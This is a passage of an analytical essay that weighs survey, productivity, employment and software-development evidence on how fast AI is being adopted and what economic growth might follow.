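| US workers (Real-Time Population Survey) | November 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% of workers |
| US firms, according to executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | November 2025 | Any AI, weighted by number of employees | 78% of the workforce |
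| Ramp's business customers | September 2026 | Paying for an AI product that month | 56% of firms |
| Former students of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses | August 2026 | Using AI in the business | 86% of firms |
| Respondents in 97 countries (McKinsey) | May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Part of the gap arises because some figures count firms and others count workers. In a town where one employer of 900 people used AI and 99 self-employed people didn't, AI would have reached 1% of firms but 90% of workers. The United States has a less extreme version of this imbalance. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workforce.

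The Census data suggest that such differences in sampling and counting are not the main reason the surveys disagree, although Allen thinks they are. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by their number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%, still less than half of what the executives reported. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions and the people answering them. Allen suggests that Census respondents, after years of being asked about goods and services, may still think only substantial use counts. About a tenth of them say they don't know. Senior executives, however, may feel some pressure to say their company uses AI.

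Workers can also use AI without their employer's knowledge. In the Census survey, 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, but staff used it for their work at 23% of firms.

Surveys of small businesses also differ in who takes part. Goldman Sachs asked 2,473 owners who had completed its business training programme, and who are probably more ambitious than the average owner. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 66% of small businesses used AI, up from 23% in 2023. In that survey, 47% said AI was creating jobs, while in the Census survey 2.3% said it had increased their own workforce. The questions differ, but hardly enough to explain a twentyfold gap, so the Chamber's respondents can't be typical of the firms in the Census survey.

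Surveys differ widely on how many people have adopted AI but agree much better on intensive use. People who rely on AI every working day are still a small minority. Only 12% of American workers used generative AI for work every day in November 2025, less than a third of those who used it at all, and a Gallup poll that Allen cites found 8%. Among the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey, 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations. In December 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reported on nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. In most of the richer ones, between 60% and 75% used generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% of people used it daily for work, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

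### The British figures

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has measured business use of AI since September 2023, without a break like the American one. Among firms with at least ten employees, the share using one or more AI technologies rose from about 12% then to about 35% by June 2026. Fitting the same logistic curve to those two figures gives a growth rate of 0.5 a year, the same as in the United States, though over nearly three years instead of one. With a 100% ceiling, half of these British firms would be using AI by autumn 2027.

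Comparisons of AI use between countries mean little unless the questionnaire is the same. On these numbers, 49% of British firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 41% of American ones. But surveys that asked the same questions in both countries found higher use in the United States. Early in 2026, 43% of American workers and 36% of British ones used generative AI in their jobs, and executives reported use at 78% of American firms and 71% of British ones. The ONS asks about specific technologies, such as language models and image processing, which may raise its figure by reminding respondents of uses they would otherwise overlook.

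British use is shallow too. The average adopter used 1.4 AI technologies in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026. Only 10% of adopters described their use as extensive, and 15% said more than half of their employees used AI in their daily work. Among firms using AI to improve their operations, 63% reported no change in headcount because of it, 6% had reduced headcount and 1% had increased it. Many others weren't sure or said the question didn't apply. These figures are a little more worrying than those from the Census Bureau, which found increases and decreases almost equally common.

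### Was it the fastest adoption ever?

People who call AI the fastest-spreading technology in history often cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the choice of apps in that comparison. They also point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that other apps grew as fast or faster at first, including the game Pokémon Go and Meta's social network Threads, so ChatGPT doesn't hold the record even for apps. Fast early growth is also a poor guide to later success. Threads, which could recruit from Instagram's existing users, went on to become "something of a dud".

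Comparing technologies at the same age makes more sense. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the Real-Time Population Survey, did this for American adults. About 20% were using the internet two years after its commercial launch, half the share that used generative AI at the same point. The PC spread even more slowly. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, about half of the population used generative AI outside work. On this measure, the enthusiasts are right that a larger share of people took up generative AI in its first three years than took up the PC or the internet in theirs.

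Generative AI has also spread quickly at work, but its lead mostly disappears there. Bick and his co-authors found that it had spread through workplaces about as fast as the PC.

Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a good explanation for why AI seems to spread faster than it does. In the 1990s most people heard about the internet years before they could afford a PC and a connection. By then they had often practised at work or at a friend's house, and there were few websites anyway. New AI features now reach everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use them. They usually decide not to, and then feel left behind.

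It is harder to tell whether people also came to depend on AI faster than on the PC, because that would require comparable figures for hours of use in the early 1980s.

### Has AI raised output?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest survey of AI's effects so far, covering nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of their firms used AI. But 89% said AI had made no difference to productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had made no difference to employment. They expected larger effects over the next three years.

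A firm that reports "no impact" from AI may have seen no change, may have benefited too little for anyone to notice in its accounts, or may still be reorganising, with the gain yet to come.

An executive could honestly report that AI has had no effect and be wrong, because the gain may be too small to notice. The executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Suppose a typical employee does the same, and the work would otherwise have taken two hours. The employee saves half an hour, or 1.25% of a 40-hour week. Losing one large customer can change sales per employee by more than that, and the employee may not spend the saved time working.

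The average reported effect was slightly positive, a gain of 0.29% over three years, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). If all of it came from the 11% of firms that reported some effect, those firms gained an average of about 2.6%. In another survey, American finance chiefs credited AI investment with a far larger gain in labour productivity, averaging 1.8% in 2025 alone, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. Both surveys collected opinions, not measurements. A few very high answers can also raise an average like this, so the two results may be closer than they look. Any gain between zero and 2% seems possible for the average firm.

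The productivity J-curve predicts a dip followed by a gain, but only for firms that invest in new procedures, data or skills. According to the Census Bureau, 64% of American adopters have changed nothing about their business. For them, it is more likely that AI has had little or no effect than that the gain is delayed. A delayed gain is plausible for the remaining third or so, and that third could still matter a good deal to the economy because big companies are more likely to be among the heavy users.

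National statistics can't yet distinguish between these possibilities. The OECD estimates that the AI adopted so far could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to multifactor productivity growth, but describes this as a potential gain that economic data don't yet fully reflect. Even if firms achieved all of it, it would be hard to detect because US productivity figures vary so much from quarter to quarter. In 2025, the official measure of output per hour fell at an annual rate of about 2% in the first quarter and rose at about 5% in the third, and AI use didn't change enough in six months to explain that swing.

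A rough calculation shows how long the wait might be. Suppose annual productivity growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of one percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. To be reasonably confident that the average has risen by d points, we need it to exceed twice its standard error, which takes about this many years of data:

n = (2 / d)²

A gain of 0.6 points would take 11 years to detect, a gain of 0.4 points 25 years, and a gain of 0.2 points 100 years. A boom of the kind Aschenbrenner or Andreessen expects would be visible almost at once, so its absence from the data is informative. But in the statistics, the slow start a techno-realist expects is indistinguishable from no effect at all. A single quarter's figures are too noisy to show whether AI is working.

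### Has it cost anyone a job?

US employment overall looks healthy, if sluggish. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, but unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs that month. Professional and business services, among the heaviest users of AI, added 17,000 jobs, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). One month is weak evidence, but if AI were causing a wave of layoffs, we would expect the losses to start in the sectors that use it most.

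The evidence of harm concerns young people starting out in jobs with many tasks that AI can do. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a review of the data up to 2025, found little sign of job losses across the economy. The effects it did find were concentrated among entry-level workers in these jobs, while senior staff kept their positions.

Studies published later in 2026 reach different conclusions about how much of this is due to AI. In August the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence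 that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians had also lost ground in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a cause affecting the whole labour market, such as greater caution among employers.

These results conflict less than the headlines about them, because they measure different things. The Stanford figure is a gap in employment between groups, which can open without total employment falling. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five move from the first group to the second. Employment in exposed jobs is now almost 10% below employment in the other jobs, though all 200 people still have a job. In that case, the gap would be evidence that AI is changing which jobs young people take, but it would not measure how many are out of work.

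A real loss could also be too small to notice in the national totals. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 1.5% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment removes fewer than three jobs in every thousand. That would be serious for the people concerned but would barely change the unemployment rate. To detect it, researchers have to look at the right age group and occupation, as the Stanford team did, and then rule out other reasons why those employers stopped hiring. The Canadian result suggests that other reasons explain at least some of the decline.

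The French finding is consistent with an effect that has only begun. A firm that wants fewer junior staff usually stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, so headcount falls slowly. If 10% of a company's employees leave each year and juniors normally fill a fifth of the vacancies, a complete freeze on junior hiring shrinks the company by only 2% in the first year. After six months, a manager might well report that AI had not changed total employment, even though new graduates could no longer get junior jobs there.

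## What does software development, the earliest heavy user, show?

Programmers took up AI earlier, and use it more heavily, than almost any other group, so effects that are lost in national averages may be visible in their work. Conditions also favour AI because programs are already digital, automatic tests catch many mistakes, and coding is among the things AI models do best. Programmers are technical, and few need a regulator's permission to try a new tool. They also leave a dated record of every stage from the first line of code to the finished product, which is one reason Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) chose to study them in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*.

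These advantages also make software a poor guide to other work. Hospitals have few automatic tests and many rules, so a change that takes programmers months could take a hospital years. Demirer and his co-authors warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields.

### Slower in 2025, probably faster since

The best-known experiment is now dated because it tested tools from the first half of 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

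In METR's (2025) trial, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR considered the misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown. The misjudgement also matters more today, since many estimates of AI's effect still come from asking users.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new recruits' time by 4%, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the speedup (METR, 2026). Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

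Withholding a few tasks from the experiment can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves nine hours on two of them and one hour on each of the rest, or 26% overall. If the developer withholds those two, the measured saving falls to 10%. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, and then couldn't say how long either job had taken. By February 2026 METR was redesigning the experiment.

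### A company that ordered twice as much

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) it accepted per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than an average.

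The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself made little difference. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, until it had doubled after about nine months. Part of that rise came from company-wide trends. He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was a gain of 46%. One stricter method gave an average gain of about 14%, though they think it understates an effect that grows over time.

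The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. These figures don't measure the value of the extra code.

The gain also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's first trial, which used mature projects, and is discouraging for banks and insurers, many of which run on old software.

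Code review became the new bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the company let AI do much of the checking. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The share that drew a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure wouldn't show whether the code was slowly becoming harder to maintain.

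### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code, through three generations of tools. The first completed lines as the programmer typed, the second worked alongside the programmer, and the third worked on a task independently and returned a result. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for a developer who adopted all three generations.

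| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. For a single stage where both inputs count equally (an assumption made here to keep the sum simple), that estimate implies:

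output = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the code arriving from the previous stage and H is the human effort available to handle it, both starting at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A rises tenfold, output rises by 26%, and no amount of extra code can raise it further.

Releases may understate the gain, because a team can put more improvements into each one. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. But data from four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, aren't encouraging either. New apps have multiplied on most of them since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. A growing share of new apps attract hardly any users. These apps may be bad, or people may need more time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues can't yet tell which.

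### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing software work into three layers: deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding means finding out what customers need and planning how to provide it. Executing means coding and debugging. Delivering includes testing, maintenance, fitting the program into a customer's systems, and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says AI is compressing only the execution layer, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with.

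If that is right, free and instant coding would raise output by at most half, by the same arithmetic that limited the insurance claim. The 30% rise in releases is below this limit. The doubling at He and colleagues' company exceeds it, but pull requests mainly measure execution, and the company had also handed part of delivery to AI.

That second point supports a competing interpretation, that coding was only the first kind of work for agents to take over and others will follow. OpenAI reports that its researchers used agents more for every kind of research work in August 2026 than in January. Fewer of them asked colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its support sessions. According to OpenAI's November update, by the autumn agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models.

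Much less of the decision-making has shifted to agents. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in August. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers who worked on the first phase of training had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

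Some of what looks like automated software delivery may be less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Skipping a review saves a company time, but the company is still responsible to the customer if the program fails.

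Narayanan's one-third therefore describes 2026 and could change. If the three layers were equal and AI took over all of execution and half of delivery, output could double. If it took over all of delivery too, output could triple. There is already good evidence that AI can take over review and debugging, but the evidence that it can decide what to build consists of a few conversations.

### How much faster are the AI companies?

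Published estimates of how much of a company's code AI writes depend heavily on how researchers detect it. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of GitHub commits. In the open-source AI projects, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. At He and colleagues' company, about 90% were labelled as AI-written. In OpenAI's September report, which gives working time instead, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

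A high share of AI-written code is also weak evidence of a large increase in released software. Suppose a developer writes as much code as before, and AI's code brings the total to 17.3 times that amount, as in the table above. AI then writes 94% of the code, but the developer releases 30% more software.

Estimates of the speed-up are meant to measure results more directly. Lifland and colleagues used several in their August forecast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports later ones from METR's investigation, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures.

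| Estimate from 2026 | What it measures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, April | Speed of coding, by their own judgement | 4 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August | Speed of coding at leading companies | 2 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, by August | All human work in AI research | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff, October | Their own productivity, by their own judgement | about 12 |
| METR, November | Growth in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 |
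| OpenAI, November | Growth in leading models' scores since August 2025, compared with an earlier estimate | 1.2 |

The largest figures are self-assessments, and the developers METR studied assessed themselves badly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the October answers very weak evidence, because staff answered informal polls with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing.

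METR's own figure of 1.9 is better evidence, since it comes from test scores, including those of models that Anthropic hasn't released. It could still be too high. The tests favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the cause, but other inputs could be.

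Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable motive, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. OpenAI's much lower figure doesn't contradict METR's. It comes from comparing 16.4 points a year with 14, and the 14 was measured over a period that began only in late 2024 and may already include some of the acceleration.

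The estimates rose during 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic then reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more, and later 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues use the trend to forecast the date of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They assume that the speed-up minus 1 keeps doubling. With Kokotajlo's figures, this quantity starts at 1 (a speed-up of 2), doubles every five months and has to reach 19 (a speed-up of 20). That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Starting from a speed-up of 1.5 would delay the date by only five months, but a doubling time of ten months would move it to early 2030. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the doubling time,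 which Kokotajlo took largely from Anthropic's staff surveys and then lengthened, partly because two other researchers thought it was longer. The surveys could still give the right doubling time if their bias is constant, but not if staff enthusiasm grows with each new model.

### What the buyers' money shows

Companies that buy coding agents are less likely to overstate their value than the people who build them. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in the first months of 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.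 These totals include chatbots and other products, so they are only a rough guide to demand for coding agents.

Such growth is hard to explain if the tools are useless, but it doesn't measure how useful they are. If a developer costs an employer $15,000 a month and an agent costs $856, the agent pays for itself if it raises the developer's output by 6%. Buyers would pay that price whether the true gain was 10% or 100%. The company's spending on Claude Code also grew more than ten times faster than its output of pull requests, so each additional pull request was becoming more expensive.

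### Have programmers lost their jobs?

In his keynote, Narayanan said the data completely contradict the idea that companies would need a tenth as many programmers if agents made them ten times as productive. He and Kapoor had looked at companies that blamed layoffs on AI, and all of them were under financial pressure. This weakens the companies' explanation but doesn't disprove it, because a firm that is short of money has the most reason to try replacing staff with software. Layoff counts also leave out jobs that companies never advertise. The Stanford economists found that employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, was 19% below that of their peers.

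How many programmers a more productive industry needs depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. If the price falls in proportion to the labour required, a productivity gain by a factor g changes employment by a factor of:

g^(ε − 1)

The exponent contains ε, the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

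| Productivity gain | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 12% fewer jobs | No change | 30% more jobs |
| 10 times | 68% fewer jobs | No change | 10 times as many jobs |

History suggests that demand for software is highly elastic. Programming tools have made developers many times more productive since machine code, and Narayanan estimates that software employment has grown roughly 10,000-fold over the same period. His and his colleagues' company also fits this pattern. Its pull requests tripled while output per developer doubled, so about 50% more people must have been submitting code, though some were managers who had started programming again. App marketplaces suggest lower elasticity, since a surge in new apps has not led people to use apps more. Demand for software inside companies may be much larger, but it is less well measured.

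So far, the record is close to what techno-realists should have expected: far more code, somewhat more software and no collapse in jobs. Narayanan expects the work to change, as it did over twenty years ago, when demand for people who only write code diverged from demand for engineers who also decide what to build and answer for the result. Accelerationists should have expected cheaper coding to produce more software that people actually use, but that hasn't shown up yet. Employment in 2026 barely tests the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and they expected the early effects to appear in the pace of research at AI companies, where METR has since found an acceleration.

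## Could AI remove the barriers to its own adoption?

Coding agents have increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software, because people still decide what to build and answer for the result. Someone who expects rapid change can accept this and object that it treats AI as a tool. A firm may have to reorganise around a new tool, but it can hire a new worker without redesigning anything. The strongest argument against slow adoption is that AI will soon arrive as a worker:

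1. A capable enough AI will learn a job as a new employee does, from documents, instructions and corrections.
2. It can also do the work of adoption itself, by connecting systems, training staff and redesigning procedures.
3. If established firms still hesitate, new firms built around AI will take their customers.
4. Electric motors and early computers could do none of this, so the decades they took are a poor guide to AI.

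*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls this dispute the "diffusion crux", where a crux is a question whose answer would change people's forecasts. Language models drafted most of the review, under the direction of researchers at the policy institute RAND. Some people think highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems, while competition between firms and countries pushes everyone to use them. Others answer that regulation, liability, infrastructure and public opposition will delay AI however capable it becomes. They can also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology widely, whether or not they had invented it.

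Sarma and colleagues suspect that nobody can settle the question until much more capable systems run into these barriers. They may be right about the conclusion, but there is already some evidence on each of the first three premises, which are about what AI can do for firms.

### Is diffusion slow, or is AI not good enough yet?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's limited use reflects a lack of ability, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he calls the usual explanation, slow diffusion, "cope" (Patel, 2025). Companies hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a bad hire is costly. He argues that an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and learn from copies of itself already working there. Once one copy had proved itself, the company could start another without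 an interview. Patel also cites the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly and expects human-level AI to do the same.

Patel thinks current models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this overlooks how useful it is that people can learn a task from a few corrections. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and he argues that nobody would build a new training system for every small task when a human assistant could learn it so easily. He adds that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use Excel or a web browser, which would make little sense if they expected models to learn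 such skills on the job soon.

In December 2025, Patel expected AI to take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do. He has since moved his AI forecasts much earlier, but his explanation of slow adoption doesn't depend on when AI reaches that level.

Patel and Narayanan both think that AI's current limits slow its adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that people who have had little success with AI may know something about those limits that the industry doesn't. But Patel expects that AI without those limits would spread extremely fast, whereas Narayanan thinks the other barriers would still take decades to remove.

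One of Patel's arguments is weak. He says that AI companies would earn trillions of dollars a year if their models could really do office work. But the companies would earn far less if their models did the work cheaply. If AI did $1 trillion worth of office work at 1% of the human wage, its makers would earn only $10 billion. The fact that most office workers still have their jobs is better evidence for his view that the models can't yet do that work.

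The comparison with immigrants supports both sides. A programmer who moves to another country may start work within weeks, but a surgeon may need years to requalify, however skilled they are. Immigrants can also sign contracts, be sued and lose a licence, which gives an employer and its customers some protection that an AI worker can't offer. The first premise is therefore plausible for jobs where the employer alone decides who is competent, but much weaker where a regulator, insurer or professional body also has a say.

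Employers also have less time to build trust in a model than in a person they get to know over years, because the model may be replaced within months. But a company can test a new model on thousands of old cases in a day, which would reduce this problem wherever the company knows the right answers.

### Can AI install itself?

Narayanan compares the idea of a drop-in AI worker to the first electric factories, whose owners replaced a steam engine with a motor and gained little. The comparison is weaker than he suggests because an AI agent, unlike a motor, can help reorganize the work around it. It can read a firm's procedures, find duplicate steps and write some of the software that connects the firm's systems.

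AI can't give itself the authority to make the changes its adoption requires. Suppose an agent proposes that an insurer's supervisors check only doubtful claims. Someone has to accept responsibility for the unchecked claims, and the supervisors may object that the plan threatens their jobs. The argument may last a year, even though the agent can write the proposal in a minute.

Better AI could still shorten that argument by offering larger savings. Managers who wouldn't fight their own staff for a 5% saving might do so for 60%, especially if a competitor had already achieved it. This is the most convincing way that better AI could weaken a barrier outside the AI system, and it doesn't require the AI to persuade anyone.

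Physical construction is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a population of superhuman AI agents might develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automating AI research would make AI much better very quickly, but says that almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies are to build, and that a shortage of skilled workers may not be the main obstacle. It suggests choosing a technology, stating exactly what the AI workers can do, and estimating how long they would need to build it.

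Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI knows of no other public attempt at such an estimate. The result suggests that physics may allow construction far faster than anything people have managed. But the calculation assumes that plenty of robots already exist, and someone has to build the first ones in ordinary factories, find the land and get permission to use it. Adding workers also can't remove the delay in clinical trials and other experiments that have to wait for a patient's body to respond.

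### New firms instead of reformed ones

A new firm has no old procedures to rewrite and no supervisors to win over. This makes the third premise the best answer to the history of electrification, in which growing industries were the first to build the best electric factories. An AI-based insurer wouldn't need to persuade its older rivals if it could undercut them.

But even a very successful entrant needs time. Suppose AI-based firms start with 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubles every year. They would reach half the market in about six and a half years. If the ratio tripled every year, they would need a little over four. Both are much shorter than the forty years it took to get the benefits of electrifying factories, but longer than it takes to release a new model.

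The law also affects whether new firms can enter a market. Anyone can start a translation or marketing company, but a bank needs a licence and enough capital to cover its losses. New businesses multiplied when Arizona let people who aren't lawyers own law firms. In Utah, the number of such businesses fell after the state tightened its rules. It is therefore easier for new firms to get around slow managers than slow regulators.

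Competition can also speed up adoption without adding much to output, as when companies use the same AI to sue each other or to outbid each other for advertising space.

Established firms could also lose business without any new competitor. Narayanan speculates that companies may stop buying software and use agents to write their own.

Chen describes a less welcome way that adoption could speed itself up. When a firm replaces staff with AI, those people spend less, other firms' profits shrink, and those firms then have more reason to replace their own staff. The effect could be large because the top fifth of American earners account for roughly half to two thirds of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI may take over. New kinds of work for people could stop the spiral. Chen presents this as a stress test, not a forecast, and low US unemployment in late 2026 suggests the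 spiral hasn't begun.

### How much growth would follow?

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. He took an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, which gives 4.6%. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision. Experiments with early AI tools suggested a saving of 14.4% of the total cost of these tasks. The gain in productivity is therefore:

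0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7% over ten years

This multiplication works well for small changes. For larger ones, the arithmetic of the insurance claim applies, provided that the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and that people and equipment no longer needed for one task can move to another. If AI cuts the cost of a share s of all tasks by a fraction c, output rises by a factor of:

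1 / (1 − s × c)

The table starts with Acemoglu's figures, followed by scenarios with progressively more powerful AI. The growth shown is in addition to what would have occurred without AI.

| Share of tasks affected | Saving on those tasks | Output after ten years (without AI = 100) | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 100.7 | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 103 | 0.3% |
| 60% | 14.4% | 109 | 0.9% |
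| 60% | 50% | 143 | 3.6% |
| 60% | 100% | 250 | 9.6% |
| 95% | 99% | 1,681 | 33% |

Acemoglu's result looks dated because general models have made many more tasks cheap to automate since 2024. But extending AI to 60% of tasks at the same saving would still add less than 1% a year. Rapid growth also requires AI to make those tasks much cheaper, and the savings shrink if people have to check everything it does.

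The fifth row shows what the Stanford economist Charles Jones means by weak links, the necessary tasks that hold back all the others. If 60% of tasks cost nothing, output rises to two and a half times its original level and then stops growing, because the economy already spends all its resources on the other 40%.

Explosive-growth models assume that AI and robots can do almost everything, as in the last row. Epoch AI notes that this is how people often argue for growth in the world economy of more than 30% a year. These models also add a feedback loop. The human workforce grows slowly, but a workforce of machines can grow as fast as people invest in it. If machines do all the work, the growth rate is roughly:

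share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If the economy invests 40% of its output, a dollar of machines produces a dollar of goods a year, and 10% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows 30% a year. If a dollar of machines produces only 33 cents of goods, growth is about 3%, close to the world economy's current rate. The forecast of explosive growth therefore depends on cheap, productive robots as much as on intelligence.

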